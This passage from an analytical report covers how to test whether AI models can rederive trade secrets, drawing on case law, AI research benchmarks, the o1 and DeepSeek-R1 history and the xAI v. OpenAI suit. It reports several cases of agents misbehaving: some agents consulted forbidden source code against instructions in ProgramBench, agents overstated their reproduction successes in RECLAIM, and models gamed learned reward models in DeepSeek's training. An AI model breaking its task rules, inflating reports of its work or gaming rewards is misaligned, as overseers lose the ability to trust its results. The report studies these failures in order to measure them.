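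Outsiders can't tell whether Claude derived the finding or got it from a leak, because they can't inspect its training data and the dispute didn't start as a controlled test. Logs of the agents' searches would show which databases they opened, but not what the model already knew. Rerunning the search on a version of Claude from before Mestre first shared the finding would avoid this problem, but an older model might fail simply because it is weaker. A current model from another developer would be a better check, provided that nobody in the group had shown it the work. If it found the same pattern from the same databases and prompt, that would show the finding can be derived without a leak, but a failure would leave the question open.

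A company should keep a dated record of which models its staff have used on each secret, because without one a tester can't know which developers' models to exclude. Mestre has since said he is moving to other developers' models, so those will also become unsuitable for testing his future findings.

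## Judging whether the model's answer matches the secret

The model's answer will rarely be identical to the holder's secret. For the lens coating, the model might get all three stages right but miss one temperature by 8°C, or it might propose a different schedule that gives an equally clear lens. The tester has to decide whether either answer counts, and the case law is of limited help.

### Exact and similar matches in court

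Some judges have protected information that differed only slightly from what was already public. Graves criticises *Synygy v. ZS Associates* (2015), a dispute over reports on incentive pay. A Synygy customer switched to ZS and gave it samples of Synygy's reports. ZS pointed out that Synygy had published many of the claimed features in a book and shown similar reports at trade shows. A federal court in Pennsylvania still let the claim proceed, crediting testimony that the customer's logo, the colour blue and the report's "totality" made the report a trade secret.

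The 2011 appeals ruling on trivial differences, *AvidAir v. Rolls-Royce*, concerned a document on how to overhaul a helicopter engine. AvidAir argued that the document added little to earlier, public versions. The court was not persuaded. It said that trade secret law exists to govern commercial ethics and, unlike patent law, does not depend on novelty. But the court ruled for Rolls-Royce because AvidAir had not shown that the document was freely available, so the court's remarks about trivial differences may not have decided the case.

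By contrast, the 1985 Illinois ruling in *Fleming Sales v. Bailey* rejected the demand for an exact duplicate of a customer list. The yellow pages or a trade publication listed many of Fleming's customers, and people in the industry knew who each other's customers were. A federal court in Virginia ruled similarly in *Trident v. Canadian Soiless* (2012), where competitors sold soil products with the same five strains of bacteria. It required Trident to prove that other companies had found or would have found it difficult to come up with "a substantially similar product."

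Graves worries that requiring an exact match would make the ready ascertainability element meaningless, because public documents seldom match a complex technology perfectly. AI models would also fail almost every test under that standard. But a loose standard can be just as misleading. If sharing the step "apply heat in stages" is enough to count as a match, nearly any curing schedule matches any other.

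A tester can avoid choosing between the two lines of cases by grading every answer twice. The strict grade requires every element of the secret, within a stated tolerance, while the functional grade requires only that the model's method work about as well as the holder's. The strict grade would be more useful in a court that reasons like the one in *AvidAir*, and the functional grade in a court that follows *Fleming* or *Trident*. The functional grade is also a better measure of commercial risk, because customers don't care whether a rival made its lens with the same oven settings.

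### Four ways to score an answer

Four scoring methods are available, and they suit different kinds of secrets.

| Method | What the grader compares | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim matching | Individual statements in the answer and the secret | Formulas, customer lists, knowledge of what fails | Trivial and essential claims count the same |
| Hidden tests of function | What the model's product does with inputs chosen by the tester | Algorithms and software | Errors outside the tests go unnoticed |
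| Recovered performance | How much of the holder's advantage the model's method achieves | Process settings | The result depends on the public method used for comparison |
| Blind expert judgement | The whole answer, with its author's identity hidden | Designs and combinations | Experts are expensive and disagree |

Machine-checked proofs need none of these, but few industrial secrets are theorems.

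### Matching claims

The usual score for claim matching is F1, which *ProjectionBench* also used. It combines two numbers. Precision (P) is the share of the model's claims that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of the secret's claims that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose an invented curing secret has five claims: the schedule has three stages, the second stage is cooler than the first, the air must be dry, the last stage is the longest, and the peak temperature is 118°C. The model makes ten claims, and four of them match. Precision is 40%, recall is 80%, and F1 is 0.64 / 1.2, or about 0.53.

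The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model gains little by claiming everything it can think of. If it made 100 claims, including all five correct ones, recall would be 100%, but precision would be 5% and F1 about 0.10.

A useless answer can still have a high F1. An answer that gets the first four claims right but wrongly puts the peak at 140°C has 80% precision and 80% recall, so its F1 is 0.80. If 140°C clouds the lens, that answer is useless to a rival who can't tell which claim is wrong. The holder should therefore mark the essential claims before the test, and an answer that misses any of them should fail regardless of its F1.

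*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used claim-level F1 to measure how well agents rediscover published findings about language models. The findings came from 30 papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. A model broke each paper into a tree of questions, from the overall research question to individual experiments. The agent received a question from one level above a main experiment, with the datasets and the measure of success, but not the experiment's design or conclusion.

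For one question, the agent had to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long input. It had to design an experiment, write the code, run it and state a conclusion. The published finding is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end, and lowest when it is in the middle. GPT-5.2 split the agent's conclusion and the published finding into claims and compared them. People checked a third of the reference cases, and the automatic grading had an F1 of 0.89 against their judgements.

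The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, averaged 41.9. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. The finding that scores vary between runs may stay useful for longer. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give. A single run could have suggested that the agent could do the task perfectly or not at all.

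The agents did worst when they needed a careful control. One paper studied racial bias in medical predictions by removing every racial indicator from patients' notes, then adding back only a race label. All four agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other signs of race, and two of them scored zero.

Claim matching could penalize an agent for finding a different answer that is also valid. That seems to have been rare here. Depending on the agent, between 76% and 95% of the false claims either contradicted the published finding or were irrelevant to the question, and at most 11% were plausible alternatives. Industrial processes probably have more valid alternatives. For example, several combinations of time and temperature can harden the same coating.

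Wang and colleagues also compared papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. These are the average scores for GPT-5 when it ran in OpenHands, an open-source agent program:

| Difficulty | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| Medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| Hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

The overall average falls from about 44 before the cutoff to about 30 after it. Contamination could explain some of this drop, but so could difficulty, because six of the seven easy tasks came before the cutoff. If both periods had the same mix of easy, medium and hard tasks, the gap would shrink from about 15 points to about 7. For an older model, o4-mini, the same adjustment leaves no gap. Wang and colleagues found no strong evidence of systematic contamination, which is fair, although a moderate effect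 could easily go undetected in groups this small.

### Predicting without explaining

*EurekaBench* (2026) tested much newer models. Geng, Wu and colleagues worked with scientists to build 26 problems in six fields, from neuroscience to plasma physics. Each problem starts with puzzling observations and lets the agent run experiments, usually in a simulator. The agent must submit a mechanism that explains the observations, both in writing and as a working program.

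The researchers scored each mechanism on whether it was consistent with basic facts of the field, how well the program predicted data the agent hadn't seen, and whether the mechanism supported a list of scientific insights. There were 306 insights across the 26 problems.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Problems where the mechanism broke a basic constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
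| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The comparison favours the scientists because some of the insight questions came from their own published work on the same problems. An agent that found something true but different would get no credit. Even so, the two best models predicted almost as well as the scientists, but explained much less.

A rival who only wants to make a clear lens doesn't need to know why a schedule works, so the low insight scores should give little reassurance to anyone whose secret is a set of process settings. Insight matters more when the secret is the reasoning itself, such as the strategy behind Comet's design choices. It also matters to a rival who must adapt a process to different equipment.

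The benchmark also shows how a judge can inflate a score. Two AI models judged the answers and could run their own experiments to see whether an insight followed from the agent's mechanism. When the judges had no simulator, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score dropped from 42.4% to 22.7%, so nearly half its score depended on the judges' work. In a trade secret test, a judge who knows the secret could fill gaps in the model's answer without noticing, so the judge should credit only what the model submitted.

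The scoring rubric also needs to be kept from the model, because a real rival would have no list of insight questions to work from. When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 these questions in advance on two problems, its scores rose substantially on both.

### Testing what the answer does

If the secret is software, the tester can judge the model's answer by running it. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 compiled programs with their documentation and asked them to write new programs that behaved the same way, using any programming language and internal design. The agents could run each original as often as they liked, but couldn't read its code or use the internet. *ProgramBench* then ran hidden tests on both versions, typically about 770 per program, and compared the results.

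None of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. These scores date from May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. Even one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, so a high percentage of passed tests doesn't necessarily mean that a program is nearly correct.

This setup is closer to lawful reverse engineering than most benchmarks, since the agent starts with the product. A real rival might have an easier time, because Yang and colleagues blocked tools that recover a program's inner workings from the compiled file. A rival could try those tools unless a contract or the law forbade it.

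Agents with internet access often looked up the original source code even though their instructions forbade it. A panel of nine AI judges flagged violations in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models tested, but the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. AI judges are therefore likely to disagree often about whether a model derived an answer or copied it, which is another reason to block agents' access to the source code.

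A program that passes the hidden tests works, but it may not contain the secret. A model might match the output of the lens maker's defect-spotting software with a completely different algorithm. The lens maker's algorithm would still be secret, but it would no longer give the company much of an advantage. The tester should report this as a functional match but not a strict one.

### How much of the advantage the model recovers

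Many process secrets make something faster, cheaper or more reliable, so the tester can measure how much of that gain the model achieves. If lower numbers are better, as with time, the recovered share is:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{T_{\text{public}} - T_{\text{model}}}{T_{\text{public}} - T_{\text{secret}}}$$

Suppose the best public method takes 100 hours to finish a batch of lenses, the secret method takes 60, and the model's method takes 70. The secret method saves 40 hours and the model's method saves 30, so the model has recovered 75% of the gain. Researchers have used a similar score in a benchmark where agents try to reproduce speed records for training a small language model.

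The result depends heavily on how well the public method is tuned. If the tester used a badly tuned version that a careful engineer could get down to 80 hours, the model would have recovered only 10 of 20 hours, or 50%. The tester should therefore have someone tune the public method about as carefully as the holder tuned the secret one.

Random variation matters most when the secret's benefit is small. If the time for the model's method could be off by four hours either way, the 75% in the first example could be anywhere from 65% to 85%. If the secret saved only five hours, the same error would move the recovered share by 80 percentage points either way. Repeated measurements can narrow this range, but for a very small benefit they may cost more than the secret is worth.

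The holder can keep a useful lead even when the recovered share is high. At 75%, the rival still needs 70 hours for a job the holder does in 60, and that difference could decide who wins a contract on price. The tester should set the required share in advance, as part of defining how close a match the threshold requires. A model can also score above 100% by finding a better method than the holder's, which would leave the secret worth little even if it is still unknown.

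### Finding the method and making it work

A model can describe the right method without being able to carry it out. The tester should score these abilities separately, because a skilled rival may need only the description, while an unskilled one also needs the model to carry out the method.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the second ability almost on its own. It gave agents 100 machine learning papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and asked them to reproduce one main result from each. Each paper described the method, so the agents only had to install software, run or rebuild the experiment, and get close enough to the published number.

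Success depended on what the papers' authors had released:

| What the agent had besides the paper | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

The third row is the closest to a trade secret that a model has just worked out, because the rival then has only a written method. Even the best agent made the method work for only about one paper in seven. People do not always succeed either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The papers and conditions were different, so that figure is only a rough guide to what humans can do.

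The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The benchmark left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best public models may do better.

In another 76 runs, the agents followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the allowed range. Nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents' mistakes, different hardware or chance caused the misses. Someone testing a model on a trade secret can reduce this problem by asking the holder to run the secret process several times on the test equipment. If the holder's own lenses vary by 5%, the tester shouldn't fail the model for missing by 3%.

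The best evidence on the opposite problem, where agents must find the method as well, comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 in model fees, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS.

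The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data from the model's internal workings. When these failed, it concluded that no such signal could help, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap." Repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program gave similar results.

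These grades don't directly measure whether the agents matched the unpublished findings. The authors knew that AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches, and marked the agents down not only for weak experiments but also for dense writing, which wouldn't matter to a rival. The study also had only two questions, too few to give a useful success rate.

A trade secret test could keep the expert graders but hide from them who wrote each answer. The tester would put the model's answers and the human participants' answers into the same plain format, shuffle them, and include the secret holder's real method as a control. Two graders who know the secret would mark each answer independently, and a third would settle disagreements. If the graders failed the holder's method, the tester would know the marking scheme was at fault.

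Physical work can also depend on unwritten know-how. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 models and others with only the internet. The group with AI did not complete the whole series significantly more often. Newer models might help more, and trained technicians need less help than novices, so we can't infer from the trial what a competitor could do. The trial is evidence only that written help may not be enough to produce a working procedure.

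### Knowing which answer is right

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had better ideas than their final papers suggest. Their early hypotheses closely resembled the original authors' hypotheses, but the agents dropped these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A tester who searched that agent's notes for a promising idea would rate it much higher than one who read only its conclusion.

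The recognition problem is that when a model produces the right answer among many wrong ones, the model and the user may both be unable to identify it.

In an invented example, a model lists 200 possible curing schedules, and exactly one is the lens maker's. Testing each schedule costs $5,000 because the lenses have to age for months. If the model can't rank the schedules, a rival must test them in random order, which will take about 100 trials and $500,000 on average but could cost nearly $1 million.

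That calculation assumes the right schedule is on the list. If it is there only half the time, the rival will sometimes pay for all 200 trials and find nothing. The average cost per success then rises to about $1.5 million.

Better ranking cuts the cost sharply. If the model always put the right schedule in its top ten, the rival would need 5.5 trials on average, or $27,500. A cheap preliminary test can save nearly as much. Suppose a $50 test always passes the right schedule and wrongly passes 5% of the others. Screening all 200 would cost $10,000 and leave about 11 schedules. The rival would then need about six full trials on average, bringing the total to about $40,000.

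Agents' reports of their own success are unreliable. In *RECLAIM*, agents reported reproducing 128 results, but the audit confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes when only 10 of its runs had passed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 when 27 had passed. A rival who trusted these reports would waste money on MiniMax-M2.7's failed methods and discard some of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's working ones.

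AI reviewers might help agents judge their own work, but there is little evidence that they do. Kirgis and colleagues let their agents request reviews from a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both of the agents' papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

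A test should therefore record how far each answer gets. Here are invented results for one model and 40 curing schedules:

| What the tester counts as success | Secrets reached |
|---|---|
| The right schedule appears anywhere among 200 candidates | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| It is among the ten answers the model submits | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| It is the model's first choice | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| A rival confirms it by trial and gets it working within the budget | 9 of 40 (23%) |

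The 60% rate shows only that the model produced the answer once, which is close to the "theoretical possibility" that the Restatement does not count. The 23% rate is the usable one because it includes the cost of finding the right candidate and making it work. It is higher than the first-choice rate because a rival can afford to test more than one answer.

The tester should publish the whole table because the gap between 60% and 23% could close quickly. Even if the model never worked out another secret, a cheaper trial or a better ranking would make some of the 24 answers it has already produced usable.

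## How long AI companies' own methods stay exclusive

AI companies treat many of their training methods as trade secrets. According to a legal overview on Mondaq, which republishes law firm articles, whatever users can observe in an AI product usually doesn't qualify, but what happens "under the hood" may. These secrets are useful to forecasters because rivals release models on known dates, and some publish how they built them. People have done most of the rediscovering so far, so the record gives a rough baseline for how long an industry of skilled competitors takes to work out a rival's method.

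### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest US high school mathematics students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 and described the general approach to training it. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve o1's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model became more accurate with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not name the learning algorithm, explain what earned a reward or describe the training problems. It also showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage".

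Much of the background was already public. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" trick, which a paper had introduced in May 2022. In February 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the learning algorithm it would later use. OpenAI's secret may therefore have been largely a combination secret, consisting of which known parts to put together and the knowledge that they would work at scale.

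Outsiders started trying to reproduce o1 almost immediately. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) covers one team's work up to 8 October, less than four weeks after the model's release. The team tried four ways of constructing "long thoughts" (extended examples of reasoning). In its main attempt, it built a tree of possible reasoning paths, used a reward model to score each step, and tried to turn the tree into a single long thought.

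On 4 October, three OpenAI researchers gave a talk about how reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break problems into steps and correct its errors. This information helps outsiders recognise a successful copy more than it helps them build one.

By November 2024, the replication team claimed in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* that it had beaten the early version of o1 through "simple distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs. The team also proposed scoring replication attempts out of 100 for how openly they documented their data and methods.

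DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after o1. It published a paper on the method and let anyone download the weights.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple procedure. DeepSeek started with a large model trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions, and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward each answer for being correct and for following the required format.

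The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, ignoring the format reward, each of these earns 1 while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much a single update can change the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal.

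Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several more stages of training to produce R1. One of these stages used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

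DeepSeek also disclosed in the paper that it avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, the model being trained tended to find ways to score well without solving the problem. Knowing this might have saved the replication team some of its work on scoring individual steps.

R1-Zero's 77.9% is slightly above the 74.4% that OpenAI reported for o1 on the same exam, so DeepSeek had a functional match on at least that test. The scores can't establish a strict match, because OpenAI's announcement didn't include a recipe to compare with DeepSeek's.

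### Two ways to count the months

OpenAI had its method to itself for longer than the four months between the releases of o1 and R1. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that the project, first known as "Q*", existed by November 2023. If so, OpenAI had the method to itself for at least fourteen months, ten before o1's release and four after.

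A company deciding whether to launch a product wants to know how long its lead will last once rivals can see the product, while a company valuing the secret itself should count from the discovery.

The release probably also helped rivals work out the secret sooner. Before it, a rival would have had to risk a large training budget on an approach that might fail. Afterwards, rivals knew that reinforcement learning on the chain of thought worked, and they had published scores to aim for. A test with the prompt "find a way to train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning" therefore measures whether a model can do the task that rivals faced after September 2024, which was much easier than the one OpenAI had faced in 2023.

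### Why the open-weight lag is a poor measure of a secret's life

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates how far the best models with downloadable weights trail the best models overall. It puts the average lag at about three months for 2023 to 2025 and about four months since January 2026. These figures measure how long rivals take to match a model's abilities. Rivals can do that without learning the method, so the figures are not a reliable estimate of how long a training secret lasts.

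Rivals may catch up by using a different method or more computing power. OpenAI reported that accuracy rises with both training and thinking time, so a rival with a less efficient method can make up some of the difference with more computing power. But a rival that knows exactly what to do may still lag for months because it can't get enough chips.

Employees also carry knowledge between companies. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* cites a 2020 state ruling that hiring someone who remembers a competitor's secrets is not misappropriation without an independent wrongful act. Other information leaks in conversation. Shlegeris writes that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him things that seem to be important proprietary information, and that he often hears gossip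 about one company from friends at another.

Distillation complicates the comparison most because a competitor can use it to reduce a developer's lead while the developer's training method is still secret. The competitor sends the developer's stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. DeepSeek did this openly with its own model R1, training several smaller models on R1's reasoning. They outperformed their original versions without going through R1's reinforcement learning.

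Shlegeris thinks developers of open-weight models have probably relied substantially on distillation. If so, their algorithms are less up to date than one would infer from the gap in abilities.

Distillation is a less convincing explanation for R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it rewarded the model for correct answers and formatting, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. OpenAI was also hiding o1's full reasoning, so there was less to copy. Still, the underlying model's training text could have contained answers from other companies' models, and outsiders can't inspect all of it.

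A rival's lag in abilities can be much shorter or longer than the time a method stays secret. In an invented example, a company discovers a method in January and in July releases a model that uses it. A rival matches the model in October through distillation but doesn't work out the method until the following April. The lag in abilities is three months, but the method stays secret for fifteen months after its discovery, or nine after the release. If the rival had instead worked out the method in August but lacked enough chips to match the model until February, the lag would have been seven months, and the secret would have lasted only one month after the release.

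For a forecast, the better end date for a method's exclusivity is when credible evidence first appears that someone else has the method, such as a paper with working code. Even this date may be late if a rival had the method earlier and kept it secret.

### How much the companies are hiding

Shlegeris doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. These developers also publish a lot about how they train their models, but tend to keep their mix of training data secret. He guesses that a company's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median answer from the employees he has asked was similar.

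Shlegeris's estimate is about what would help a well-connected safety researcher, which is a different kind of value from the one trade secret law protects. He considers algorithms the least important part of what insiders know. A better data mix might be very valuable to a competitor but almost worthless to him. The estimate also covers all of a company's private information together, so it doesn't show how long any particular secret will last.

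OpenAI's o1 is the best evidence that undisclosed methods matter. OpenAI raised its score on a hard exam from 12% to 74% with an approach it had kept secret for at least ten months. Shlegeris also says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla scaling laws", which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. He also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning for agents would not be enough to produce massive gains. Competitors can't discover a disappointing result like that by studying a finished product.

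Undisclosed code and settings can keep some of their value after a method's main idea is published. The agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested seldom got a published method to work without its authors' code.

The two positions are compatible if AI companies have a few very valuable secrets and many minor ones. Shlegeris's 2.5 months may be a fair summary of the total, but it would probably be far too low as a forecast for the next breakthrough like o1. He expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes companies to release models quickly. But he thinks it could grow again if one company pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its research, because that company would be under less pressure to release anything. Its rivals would then lose the clues that releases provide, so secrets might last longer even as models got better at working them out.

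### Can models find the methods themselves?

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested this using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight high-end chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants set 21 records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3. The code for each record is public.

The researchers turned these records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had to make it faster. It was scored on the share of the next record's improvement that it recovered. Some agents received no hints, while others received a description of the next improvement as pseudocode (an outline of a program), ordinary text, a short paper or a combination of these. The researchers tested four models with five search methods and ran each setup three times, for a total of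 6,840 runs.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. These are the results with hints, where each range covers the five search methods:

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Text | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
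| Pseudocode and text | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

The test without hints is closest to deriving a secret. The score of below 20% may overstate the models' ability to do this, because they might have seen some of the records in training. An agent with hints already has the secret, so its score measures whether it can make the method work. The best combination recovered less than half of the improvement, even with three descriptions of what to do.

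More information sometimes made the agents perform worse. One record relied on a software tool released in August 2024, possibly after the training cutoffs of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. When Zhao and colleagues added a blog post explaining the tool, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6%.

In a separate test, mistakes also accumulated when o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code instead of the contestants' code. Even with all the hints, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third. A commercial training system combines many methods, so a rival whose agent gets each of them partly right could end up with a system that performs no better than the public one.

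All four models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are useful as the starting point of a trend but are a bad guide to current models. More recent studies use different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with these scores, but they suggest that agents now struggle with different parts of the work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could already do the engineering, but they abandoned good ideas too early.

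Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, gave agents up to eight hours per run on ten machine learning contests and compared their solutions with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions per contest. The agents' approaches were more novel than those of medal-winning humans but performed worse. The models were GPT-5, which is more than a year old, and the smaller Qwen3-32B, so newer models may do better.

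An agent that explores unusual approaches would tend to get a low strict grade in a trade secret test. It could still earn a good functional grade, but the results of these contests suggest it usually wouldn't.

AI training methods should still be among the easier secrets for models to work out, because an agent can test an idea by running code. Each run by the speedrunning agents took about ten hours on eight chips. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, a run costs about $200, less than many physical experiments. People have also found some commercially useful ideas at this scale. The contest produced Muon, a training algorithm that other researchers later found helpful for much larger models.

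The value of other methods only becomes clear in large training runs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its reinforcement learning (10,400 steps with 512 answers each). An agent could have proposed DeepSeek's recipe in a few minutes, along with a dozen equally plausible ones. A rival would still have had to pay for large runs to learn which one worked, so a company with plenty of chips could use the agent's suggestions long before a hobbyist could.

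### Copied or derived: xAI v. OpenAI

When two companies have similar methods, outsiders usually can't tell whether one copied the other. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised this question, but the court never ruled on it.

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight departures but to no misconduct by OpenAI. Courthouse News reported that two of the former employees had admitted keeping work chats on their personal devices. Lin thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but they weren't defendants in this case.

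xAI tried again in March. By then its case had narrowed to one event: a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had revealed how it used reinforcement learning and other late-stage training for its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reported.

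According to Mondaq, she found that xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew or should have known it was hearing trade secrets. She also found that, even if Li had disclosed some, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them. Under federal law, a company is liable only if it actively acquires a secret, discloses it or uses it, so passively hearing one in an interview isn't enough.

xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, reports that xAI gave notice of the appeal on 13 July and that OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs hours later. Lin's court refused that request on 30 September. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that the court found xAI's allegations insufficient but not "objectively specious".

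If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used its methods. A June 2026 analysis on Mondaq explains why this would have been difficult. In ordinary software cases, the product may contain signs of copying. For example, a judge let Autodesk's claims against ZWCAD proceed after Autodesk alleged that ZWCAD's products had the same odd bugs as its own. A language model offers few such clues, because even its developers can't fully trace how a particular part of its training affected its behaviour.

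Using a physical method can leave more witnesses than training an AI model, which a company can do entirely on computers that outsiders never see. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging among other things that OpenAI had an Apple supplier carry out Apple's metal-finishing technique. Apple hasn't proved this, but a supplier can testify about what a customer asked for.

Courts sometimes infer copying from how quickly a competitor develops its technology. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), two former WeRide executives had allegedly copied its self-driving software and started a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed these independently in that time, and the judge issued a preliminary injunction against AllRide. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual position as WeRide's,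 the only place where the allegedly stolen code would have been useful.

That inference will weaken as AI models improve. An expert's claim that ten weeks is impossible depends on an estimate of how long honest development would take, and a capable agent could shorten that time considerably. A controlled test would give the court better evidence than the expert's estimate. If a public model from the relevant period derived the method within ten weeks in most runs, the defendant's speed would be weak evidence of copying. Failure in every run would somewhat strengthen the plaintiff's case, though the defendant's engineers might have been better than the model.

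Neither result would show what the defendant did. A court needs dated records of the defendant's experiments, including failed ones, to determine that. A company that derives a valuable training method on its own should therefore keep such records, even if it never intends to publish the method.

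## Projecting the date at which a secret becomes reproducible

A single test shows how many secrets a public model can work out today. To forecast when models will cross the threshold while its six settings stay fixed, the tester must also assume how fast models will improve. The tester can fit a curve to repeated tests, extrapolate the length of task that models can complete, estimate how quickly secrets of a given kind disappear, or ask forecasters. These methods need different data and can give dates that are years apart. The lens maker's figures below are all invented.

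### Fitting a curve to repeated tests

Suppose the tester runs the best public model on 20 curing schedules every six months. The model works out 2 at the start, 5 at month 6 and 9 at month 12, or 10%, 25% and 45%. A straight line through those percentages would pass 100% in month 32, which is impossible. Testers therefore usually convert each success rate p to its log-odds first:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

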